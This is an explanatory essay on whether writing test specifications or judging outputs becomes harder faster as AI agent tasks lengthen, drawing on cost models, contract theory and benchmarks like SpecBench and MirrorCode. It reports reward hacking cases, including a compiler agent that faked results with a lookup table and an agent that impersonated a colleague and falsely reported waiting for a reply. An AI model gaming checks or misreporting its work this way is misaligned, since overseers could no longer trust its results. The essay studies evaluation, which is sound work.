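# Writing a specification or judging the result: which gets harder faster as AI tasks become longer and more open-ended

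## Checkers, judgments and the ways a task can grow

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages, and reading the results. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning: the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Developers also use scores to compare finished agents. Both uses require someone to decide what counts as success. A developer can write a definition that a computer can apply, called a programmatic specification, or checker. Alternatively, a person or a second AI model can assess each piece of work, which is called per-sample judgment. Both methods work well on small tasks, but researchers disagree about which deteriorates more as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

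OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. To raise that figure, developers have to score attempts at tasks of this length, and it takes a long time to write a good test suite for such a task or to read through a finished run.

### One function, scored three ways

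Suppose the task is to write a function that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list. A developer writes five tests, each with an input list and the correct output. A computer can then run ten attempts or ten million against the same tests. The developer does all the thinking before seeing any attempts.

Alternatively, an experienced programmer reads each attempt and decides whether it is good enough. The programmer does not have to anticipate faults, because a competent reader notices when one attempt crashes on an empty list or another is unreadable. However, the programmer has to think through every new attempt from the start.

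A rubric combines the two. Someone writes a list of criteria once, and a judge, usually an AI model, applies it to each output. The criteria for a function might be that it ignores capitalization, that it leaves the original list unchanged, and that a colleague could maintain it. Tests could check the first two, but the third depends on the judge's good sense. The rubric also depends on its writer having thought of the right criteria.

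Any of these methods can pass bad work (a false positive) or fail good work (a false negative). A function that misses duplicate addresses differing only in capitalization will pass if none of the five test lists contains such a pair. A correct function can fail if the request leaves the order of the addresses open but the tests accept only one order. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes tests that require a typographical error as the correct output, in coding tasks built from real software changes. Judges make both mistakes too, by overlooking a bug or by marking down an unfamiliar style.

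Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure without doing what its designers intended. An agent that stores the five expected lists and returns them has hacked the tests. The Qwen Team classes reward hacking as a special case of the false positive in which the agent actively exploits leaked information, for instance by fetching the accepted fix from the internet. The team attributes ordinary false positives to gaps in the tests.

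A fix that the agent fetched may look flawless in the final code. To catch it, someone has to inspect the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's run, including its reasoning, actions, tool results and final output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a task by an outcome condition *G*, a set of invariants *I* that must hold along the way, a set of authorised actions *A* and a budget *B*. It defines a trajectory as the sequence of states, actions and observations *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, … , *x*_T. The agent completes the task if *G* holds in the last state, *x*_T. It completes the task within policy only if every action *a*_t also belongs to *A* and the invariants hold where they apply.

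Outcome judgment covers the final result, while process judgment covers whether the steps were sound, or where they went wrong. In one run that the same study recounts, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failed outcome is easy to see because there is no repository and no server, but a reader has to go through a log of 201 events to find the renaming. Another run the team examined ended with a correct answer and failed only in its procedure.

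### Length and open-endedness

The usual measure of a task's length is its task horizon, the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this measure standard and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Experts attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. For each agent, METR then fits a curve relating human time to the agent's probability of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

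A large amount of work is not necessarily a long task in this sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. This affects scoring, because a grader can mark the mathematics problems one at a time but may be unable to assess the tenth repair without knowing the previous nine.

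Steps, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and lines of code are rougher measures and can mislead. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks define horizon inconsistently, and propose counting the fewest effective actions that an optimal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 counts as eight actions, no matter how many extra clicks an agent makes. They also lengthen tasks by joining several independent ones into a single workflow, but METR would not call the result long unless the parts interacted in some way.

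An agent's wasted clicks can make more work for a judge. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University point out in their study of dependable agents that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Testing the final result takes the same effort in both cases, but someone reviewing the process has four times as much to read. Part of the work of judging therefore depends on how the agent does the task, whereas the work of writing a specification depends on what the task requires.

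Open-endedness is a separate property: how many different results would be acceptable, and how far anyone can state in advance the criteria for accepting them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and experts agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Either kind can be short or long:

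| | Crisp | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Write a function that removes duplicate addresses from a list | Write a paragraph of advice for someone who is considering a job offer |
| Long | Port a large program to another programming language so that it behaves exactly as before | Carry out a research project, from choosing the question to stating what the results mean |

The port counts as crisp despite its size because the old program serves as a reference implementation, so running it gives the correct answer for any input. The research project has no such reference. Most real work falls between these extremes, and a task that appears crisp can contain a lot of fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues cite automated red-teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to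 interpret what happened, and there is no pass mark for those choices.

Most published time horizons come from tasks with crisp success criteria. METR says that it designed its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can evaluate, and that most jobs are not like that. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects for cut-and-dried tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. METR's figures can still be valid measurements of length, but his point means they shouldn't be read as measurements of length and open-endedness together.

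METR has begun to widen the range of its tasks because, as it had already warned, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, has a longer full title, which includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added both longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves, which is per-sample judgment, and considered none of them useful.

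### Hard to specify, easy to judge

Judges can do without criteria stated in advance, so they can handle some fuzzy tasks that are very hard to specify but very easy to judge. One of the AI Security Institute paper's examples is deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write a rule about pixels that admits every bus and excludes every lorry, but almost anyone can look at the picture and answer correctly. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class, because people can tell good prose from bad reliably enough to train a model on their verdicts.

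The paper calls other fuzzy tasks hard to supervise because human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Its example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. A developer can cancel out random errors by adding judges, but a larger panel of physicists in 1880 would only have been more confident about the aether, because most of them shared the same mistaken belief.

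Training on such verdicts makes the problem worse. An agent trained on reviewers' approval stops making the errors they catch but keeps making the ones they miss, so its remaining mistakes are concentrated where human review is weakest. Physicists abandoned the aether because later experiments showed the theory was wrong, but a training run has to be scored long before such a correction could arrive.

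A specification can also be easy to write when the result is hard to judge by reading. Someone who reads fifty thousand lines of ported code will probably miss a few places where the new program behaves differently from the old one. Running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs can expose these differences without anyone having to understand the code.

### The case against tests and the case against judges

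The Qwen Team argues against using tests for long code-generation tasks, in which an agent builds a complete project from a description in ordinary language. The description specifies what the software should do and how other programs connect to it, but leaves its internal design open. A suite that covered every feature and corner case could easily need hundreds of tests, too many for people to write by hand for every training task. Each implementation also has corner cases of its own, which test writers cannot anticipate before the program exists. The first problem is one of size, and money or automation could relieve it. The second comes from the open-endedness of the task.

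The Qwen Team says that an improving model can exploit AI judges, and that human experts are reliable but impossible to scale. To evaluate long projects, it chose an AI agent that inspects each generated codebase and runs its own tests, though it calls even this an approximation.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued against relying on human judges three years earlier, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's assessments of a model's outputs as the training signal. Models take on harder tasks as AI improves, but Leike wrote that the difficulty humans can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected human feedback to begin failing once tasks passed that limit. If a model wrote an entire codebase, for example, reviewers would miss subtle bugs, as human programmers do now.

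Leike's limit applies to people working without help, and it concerns difficulty rather than length. A spectator who does not understand the moves in a hundred-move chess game can still see who won. Leike also did not think the limit was final. If a second model points to a suspected bug and gives the input that triggers it, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

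So the Qwen Team and Leike can both be right about what breaks, and neither shows which breaks faster. They disagree more generally about whether evaluating is easier than producing. Leike thinks it is in most domains, including academic research. The Qwen Team holds that this is now reversing for coding agents, because models readily produce elaborate solutions while reliable verification lags behind. Some of the disagreement comes from what each means by evaluation. The Qwen Team's version is much more demanding, because it needs a score that stays trustworthy while a model trains against it, whereas Leike's evaluator only has to confirm a flaw that an assistant has already located.

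Some people who forecast AI progress doubt that checkable and uncheckable work will remain distinct on long tasks. A coding task that takes a person months may have a good test at the end, but if nothing can be checked along the way, the agent gets one verdict on thousands of decisions and little indication of which ones led to it. The training signal may then be hardly better than on a short task with no test. Long coding tasks also tend to be vaguer than short ones, so length and open-endedness would increase together in practice, even though the grid separates them. This is a prediction about training, and the forecasters are less sure that it extends to mathematics. A long task with a reliable final test also still differs from one scored by a flawed judge, because the test can give a correct verdict after three months, while the judge may give wrong ones every ten minutes.

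## How to compare the two difficulties: cost, error and number of samples

A developer can write a poor test suite for a three-month project in an afternoon, or skim the finished project in ten minutes and give it a mark. Neither job gets much harder as projects grow if wrong verdicts don't matter. To tell which method degrades faster, we therefore have to fix a tolerable rate of wrong verdicts and compare how much work each method needs to stay within it.

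### The break-even number

Let *S* be the cost of writing a checker that gives the wrong verdict on a fraction *e* of outputs. Let *J* be the cost of judging one output with the same error rate *e*, and let *N* be the number of outputs to score. The developer pays *S* once but pays *J* for every output, so writing the checker is cheaper when

*N* > *S* / *J*

Suppose the checker takes 40 expert hours to write and each judgment takes 2 hours. The break-even is then 20 outputs. Five outputs take 10 hours to judge, so a checker would waste 30 hours. Two hundred outputs take 400 hours to judge, ten times the cost of the checker. (Running the checker also costs something. If that cost is *c* per output, the break-even becomes *S*/(*J* − *c*), but *c* is usually tiny next to an expert's time.)

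If the task grows so that *S* rises to 400 hours and *J* to 20, both methods take ten times as long and the break-even point stays at 20 outputs. If *J* rises only to 4, the break-even point moves to 100. Specification gets harder faster than judgment exactly when *S*/*J* rises. In either case, a developer who has to score 300 outputs would still spend less time writing the checker than judging each output, so the method that gets harder faster can still take less time overall.

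Developers rarely hold the error rate fixed. Their time is limited, and someone with 40 hours for a suite that needs 400 will leave many gaps in it. The growing difficulty then appears as a rising error rate instead of rising hours. A comparison of error rates means little unless it also gives the hours spent on each method.

The error rate also has to cover the whole task, including whatever the checker ignores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. If a quality has true weight *w* and the evaluation does not cover it, the agent acts as though its weight were (1 − λ)*w*, where λ is the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour. If the evaluation covers the quality, λ*r* is added to that weight, where *r* is the quality's weight in the score. The agent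 therefore shifts effort away from unscored qualities. A test suite that is right 99% of the time about speed and correct output may be wrong far more often about whether the program is good overall, particularly after an agent has trained against it.

### From one job to hundreds of attempts

A company that asks an agent to rebuild its billing system has only one result to judge (*N* = 1), so judging it is cheaper unless writing a checker costs less than a single judgment. That can happen if the old billing system still runs and can serve as a reference implementation, but most one-off jobs don't have one.

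For such jobs, the cost of judgment limits what a company can safely delegate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. They suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because people can check them in seconds. On long tasks, they expect firms to deploy unverified work because it is cheap to produce but expensive to check. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure *J*. They also warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence when the two have the same blind spots. In that case *J* falls but *e* rises, so the fall in *J* overstates the saving.

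Training is very different because the model attempts each task many times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and that developers reuse the task in five runs, so *N* = 320. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the computing costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over the life of the task. They conclude that AI companies should spend a few thousand dollars on making each task, since a cheap task would waste the computing. They wrote this for Mechanize, which sells training environments and gains if customers agree.

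Their figure for *N* still looks reasonable. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) independently guessed 100 to 1,000 attempts per environment, with further reuse until the environment becomes obsolete. But he thought Mechanize might overstate average spending per environment by a factor of ten or more, because many training tasks are small and companies pay less for computing than they charge their customers.

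Barber and Denain later collected prices from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments, for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and prices of $20,000 were rare. The software in which the agent works costs extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. This expense does not belong in *S*, because one replica can support hundreds of tasks and the agent needs the software however its attempts are scored. The price of a task covers both the instructions and the grader, so it is a rough upper limit on what the grader costs.

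If a $2,000 task is used to score 320 attempts, it costs $6.25 per attempt. That would pay for less than four minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour, the rate ryan_greenblatt assumes for a decent software engineer. Having a person spend two hours judging each of the 320 attempts would cost $64,000, about 27 times Mechanize's estimate of the computing cost. Even the price of a rare $20,000 task would pay for less than 40 minutes of human judging per attempt.

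Graders at these prices may be less accurate than a careful judge. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, although some make better engineering decisions than others. A founder said of graders that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". Those iterations count toward *S*, but someone has to read attempts to find out what went wrong, so writing a good checker usually involves a fair amount of judging.

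The scorer also needs a lower error rate on hard tasks. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, because it learns nothing from a task that it always fails. Suppose it succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the scorer passes all of those but also 5% of the failures. In a thousand attempts, 20 successes and 49 failures pass, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts are failures. The same 5% would do little harm on a task where the model succeeds half the time. If agents succeed less often on longer tasks, developers need a smaller *e* there, which raises both *S* and *J*.

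People can judge some outputs and train a reward model to score others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, mention methods in which a system learns to predict the reward from human feedback on a subset of actions. If 500 two-hour judgments are enough to train a reward model, it takes 1,000 expert hours plus computing. If the model then scores 320 attempts at each of a hundred tasks, that is less than two minutes of expert time per output. Building a separate 40-hour checker for each task would take four times as many expert hours. The difficulty is again the error rate. A reward model may match its human judges on outputs like those they saw but fail on strange ones that an agent finds during training, and correcting it takes more human judgments.

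### Two illustrations of growth

The discussion so far does not show how quickly *S* and *J* rise. Two simple calculations, which are illustrations rather than measurements, make each method seem unworkable on large tasks.

A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features that can interfere with each other. Ten features form 45 pairs, and one hundred form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If every pair needs its own test, the work of specifying the program grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

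Wang and Huang turn this into a theorem about agents with tools. They assume that an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 separate qualities to evaluate, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. If α = 0.1, that minimum is about 15 qualities for ten tools and 595 for a hundred. A developer who can evaluate all 15 would, with ten times the effort, cover only about a quarter of the 595. The covered share falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of that number.

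Modular design can remove most of these interactions. If each feature affects only four others, ten features have 20 interacting pairs and a hundred have 200, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of features. Wang and Huang rule this out by keeping α constant. They justify a positive α by arguing that tools that never interact would be no better together than apart, but the share of interacting pairs can stay positive and still shrink as a system grows. One end-to-end test can also exercise many pairs at once. How quickly gaps appear in real test suites has to be measured.

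Wang and Huang apply the theorem to human ratings as much as to written checks, so it is not an argument for replacing tests with judges. A judge does have one advantage, because the judge of a single run has to consider only the interactions that occurred in it, while someone writing a checker has to prepare for interactions that might occur in any run.

The corresponding calculation for judgment concerns a reader who goes through a trajectory step by step and assesses each step correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of assessing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ:

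| Steps | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

This is too simple because someone judging the outcome need not read every step. They can run the ported program or try the repaired website without knowing how the agent got there. Even when someone judges the process, most misreadings may not change the verdict. If five steps determine whether a run was acceptable, and the reader knows which five, the chance of reading them all correctly is 95%. Debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides before a judge, is meant to direct attention to such steps.

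The chance of judging a long run correctly also depends heavily on whether readers' errors are independent. If three readers assess every step, each is right 99% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority view is wrong on about 3 steps in 10,000. The chance of assessing 100 steps without a mistake then rises from 37% with one reader to 97% with three, while *J* only triples. Voting doesn't help when all three readers share a misconception, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. Readers may also become less accurate during a long run, because a misunderstanding at step 10 affects how they read step 60, but only studies of actual readers can show how large that effect is.

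Under the two pessimistic assumptions, when a task grows tenfold, *S* rises with the number of pairs from 40 hours to 4,400, and *J* rises with the length from 2 hours to 20. The break-even therefore goes from 20 outputs to 220. *S* has grown by a factor eleven times as large as *J* has, yet at *N* = 320 the checker still takes fewer hours than judging, 4,400 against 6,400. At $100 an hour, the checker would cost $440,000, far above any price that Barber and Denain report for a task. A developer would probably accept a worse error rate from either method, or look for a way to divide the task.

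### Contracts that leave gaps

Economists and lawyers studied this choice long before language models existed. A client who hires a builder can try to write down every requirement in advance, or can leave some matters open and settle them when they arise. A complete contingent contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to a perfect reward function, and argue that both are routinely impossible. People cannot think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the ones they do think of costs money. Some facts cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them at reasonable cost. As an AI example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system circled the targets collecting points without ever finishing the race.

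*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete reward would have to correctly value every possible answer to every possible input. It adds that the consequences of incomplete contracting for these models need more study.

When the parties cannot list outcomes in advance, the theory predicts that they will deliberately write an incomplete contract. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or leave the gaps to a third party, such as a court, that will be better informed later. Repeatedly patching a grader between training runs is similar to planned renegotiation, while a judge who reads each output is more like the court. This favours judgment for open-ended tasks, since a judge can respond to a design that nobody foresaw.

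The prediction depends on a judge who knows more after the event than the drafter knew before it, and who can establish what happened. A long trajectory can undermine both conditions. If an agent's log is too long for anyone to verify with reasonable effort, the judge can't use the decisive fact any more than the contract could. The theory therefore supports judgment when the difficulty comes from open-endedness, but much less when it comes from length.

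Human contracts also work because the parties can predict how others will fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid to carry boxes across a room who finds a vase in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that a court, an employer or her own conscience would object to breaking it. A robot rewarded for moving boxes would not infer this implied term unless someone built in the ability to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect any robust solution to need that ability. An agent with this ability would need less supervision of either kind, but someone would still have to check that it had inferred the right terms.

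Lawyers also distinguish rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates this timing from how detailed a law should be. The same separation is useful for AI, since a judge can work through forty detailed criteria or give a general impression, and a checker written in advance can be three lines long. The break-even reasoning also carries over. Choosing a number for a speed limit is worth the effort because the limit applies to millions of journeys, but writing a rule for a dispute that will never recur is not.

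### Bonuses that no formula can set

Incomplete contracting explains why someone might want a judge. Related research in economics is about how much to rely on a judge whose accuracy is in doubt. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy study a firm that can pay a worker by a fixed formula, by a manager's assessment, or by both. One of the business cases in their 1993 working paper is Sears, a department-store chain that paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised. The mechanics responded by persuading customers to authorise unnecessary repairs.

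In the model, the worker chooses an effort *a*, and a real contribution follows with probability *a*. A court cannot verify the contribution, so the formula has to reward a proxy that appears with probability *μa*. The multiplier *μ* averages 1 but varies, and only the worker sees it before choosing how hard to work. On days when it is high, a little effort produces a good score and not much value. If a bonus of 1 would be right for a perfect measure, the best bonus for the proxy alone is

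1 / (1 + var *μ*)

With a variance of 1, the firm should pay half the bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson from related work by Holmström and Milgrom. In that work's example, paying a teacher a fixed salary can be better than paying based on test scores, because score-based pay would draw the teacher's effort away from creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. For AI training, this suggests weakening the reward from a checker that covers only part of the task, and sometimes removing that reward.

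A manager's assessment can reward what the proxy misses. The basic model assumes that the firm and the worker both see the true contribution, so it is not evidence that judgment works. In that model, the manager's assessment is limited by honesty, because the firm saves money by denying a deserved bonus and will pay only if its reputation is worth more than the saving. A good enough formula can make the subjective bonus unworkable, because a firm that can fall back on the formula loses less by breaking its workers' trust. These concerns about honesty apply poorly to training, since a developer gains nothing by withholding an earned score from an AI model.

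Baker and colleagues then allow the manager's assessment to be distorted too. As the assessment becomes less accurate, the firm should rely less on it and more on the formula. Incomplete contracting theory favors using a judge when nobody can list the outcomes, but under this model the firm should return to explicit measures if the judge deteriorates. Making a task longer and more open-ended strengthens both arguments, because the outcomes become harder to list and the judge becomes less accurate.

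Their example is a law firm, a composite from a case by the consultant David Maister. While the firm was small, its founders watched the partners closely and divided the profits at their own discretion. As it expanded into many areas of practice, the partners stopped believing that a committee knew enough to judge them, and the firm turned to billable hours, fees collected and similar figures. This mechanism is plausible, since growth made the partners' work harder to assess from outside and the figures were easy to collect. But the evidence is thin, because the working paper only sketches the relevant extension of the model and the firm is a composite.

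The working paper also considers ways to improve the judgment. Several supervisors with unrelated biases are harder to game than one, for the same reason that three independent readers judge a trajectory better than one. A supervisor can also adjust how much an objective score counts after seeing the conditions behind it. In training, that might mean running the tests on every attempt and reading some of the suspicious attempts that pass before deciding how much to reward them. The law firm's committee kept similar discretion by collecting the figures but refusing to publish fixed weights, because it feared that partners would do what the formula rewarded instead of what was best for the firm.

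## Test suites on long tasks, with and without a complete reference

One way to find gaps in a test suite is to have an agent build a program against it, then run a second suite that the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the study's reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

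For each task, the agent receives a written description, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. It can run those tests repeatedly while it works. The hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in a single query. The description requires such combinations and includes a warning that users will need them, so a program that follows it should pass both suites, as the reference version does.

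Zhao and colleagues then take the difference between the two pass rates, which they call the reward hacking gap:

Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test

Here *s*_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*_test is the share of hidden ones. A database that passes every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 points.

In roughly 2,000 runs, most agents came close to a perfect visible score, and the gap between visible and hidden scores rose with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size leaves most of the variation unexplained (*R*² = 0.21). Some small tasks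 have awkward interactions, and some large ones divide neatly into modules.

### The same fifty tests for a larger program

Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by saying that the connections inside a program multiply much faster than the tests of its single features. This is the reasoning behind the earlier calculation of feature pairs. Their data cannot confirm it, however, because the visible suites hardly grew at all:

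| Lines in reference version | Average lines | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 |

The kernel is about seventy times as long as the JSON parser but has 36 visible tests to the parser's 45. (The study's full task list puts nine tasks in the largest group instead of eight, which lowers that group's average to 48 visible tests.)

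In the terms used earlier, SpecBench holds the cost *S* roughly constant and records the rise in the error rate *e*. It doesn't show how many tests would have kept the gap steady, or whether writing that many would have been practical.

The hidden suites are also programmatic specifications. They average about a hundred tests each and exposed the faulty programs, so tests of combined features can find these failures even in large programs. But the hidden suites didn't grow with program size either, so they probably miss more failures on the largest tasks, where the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

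One of the study's experiments comes closer to testing whether more specification would help. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, barely changed on several other tasks, and rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They attribute the rise to conflicting demands that the larger suite placed on tightly connected code. They conclude that richer tests help when the agent could already do the work but lacked the signal.

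These results are hard to interpret because the gap is a difference between two scores. Adding difficult tests to the visible suite can lower *s*_val, which narrows the gap even if the program hasn't improved. The hidden pass rate alone would measure improvement more clearly.

### Cheating, or failing to join the parts

In the most blatant case in the study, the agent building a C compiler ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up each input in the table and prints the stored answer without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software managing the run kept whichever version had the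 higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share a record of things like column names. In the database with the 65-point gap, the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had brought in from another table. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking. A gap can therefore come from either cheating or a failure of this kind, and a program that fails both suites completely has a gap of zero.

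A developer who relies on the visible tests gets a false positive in either case. The cause still matters because the number of false positives depends partly on how much bad work the agent produces. Even a poor test suite would look reliable if the agent made no mistakes. In the study, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. So some of the growth in the gap probably comes from agents finding large programs harder to design and therefore writing more faulty ones.

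A longer search can also widen the gap between the score and the real aim, even when the tasks stay the same length. An earlier version of the study, reprinted in its appendix, had agents speed up short programs for graphics chips. The agents were scored on the speed of each program on its own, but the real aim was to train a whole AI model faster. After ten rounds of changes, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the score than on the real aim. After a hundred rounds, it was 57.8 points higher. Agents usually need more rounds on longer tasks, so a trend with task length may partly reflect the number of rounds.

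### Tests that reject correct solutions

SpecBench deals with bad work that tests accept. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two widely used coding benchmarks found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 of them that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82, had such tests. In SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, it found flaws in about 30% of 731 problems.

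Comparing these figures with the 30% doesn't show whether tests get better or worse as tasks get longer. The 59% comes from 138 problems that OpenAI chose because models failed them. Flawed tests were bound to be overrepresented in that group, since a test that rejects correct work makes models fail. The 82 problems with flawed tests are only about 16% of the full 500, but that is a minimum because the other 362 problems may have flaws as well. The two benchmarks also differ in more than the length of their tasks.

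Rejecting correct work is more closely tied to open-endedness than to length. Tests can demand an arbitrary detail of one solution, such as the Qwen Team's typographical error, even in a ten-line repair. (Reviews by project maintainers, discussed later, look for the opposite error in code that passed.)

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR and launched it in June 2026. Agents rebuild 25 existing programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The original programs serve as reference implementations. An agent can run the original with any input, read its documentation and study example tests, but it cannot see the source code or use the internet.

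To pass, the new program must print exactly what the original prints on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of them hidden. The inputs come from the original programs' test suites and real data, or were generated with AI help. Because running the original gives the expected output, writing a test mostly means choosing an input.

Epoch AI also took precautions against cheating. A lookup table like the one in SpecBench would fail the hidden tests. An agent might instead write a program that secretly calls the original, so scoring takes place on a separate system that has no copy of it. When the researchers told an agent to cheat, it failed in every trial with the current setup.

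In the best-documented result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command that edits date annotations. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so they count as failures, although Epoch AI considers the program nearly perfect.

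At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model could rebuild the small programs, but none could finish any of the large ones, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of their tests. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The tests could still score it the same way as a one-hour run, so nobody had to read 19 days of actions to learn whether it had succeeded.

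Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the exact specification also helps the agents keep working. They can work through many times the text that fits in a model's context window, because they can check how much of the program already matches it. He thinks the same setup could extend from trivial utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

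Published line counts are an unreliable guide to how large MirrorCode's tasks already are. Adamczewski puts one of its largest targets, Apple's configuration language Pkl, at roughly 100,000 lines, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives 61,000. It is also unclear how long these tasks are in METR's sense. A reader commenting under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of the programs are collections of simple, separate functions, which an agent can write one at a time. A toolkit with 40 commands may closely resemble METR's thousand separate mathematics problems. The interpreters are probably better examples of long tasks, since a program in the interpreted language can combine any of its features.

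Another limit of MirrorCode is that models may have seen the programs' original source code in training. Epoch AI found successes on programs that showed no sign of memorization and failures on some that did, but it cannot rule out that memorization affected the results. The tests also compare only what the programs print, so unmaintainable code passes as easily as clean code.

### Writing the tests automatically

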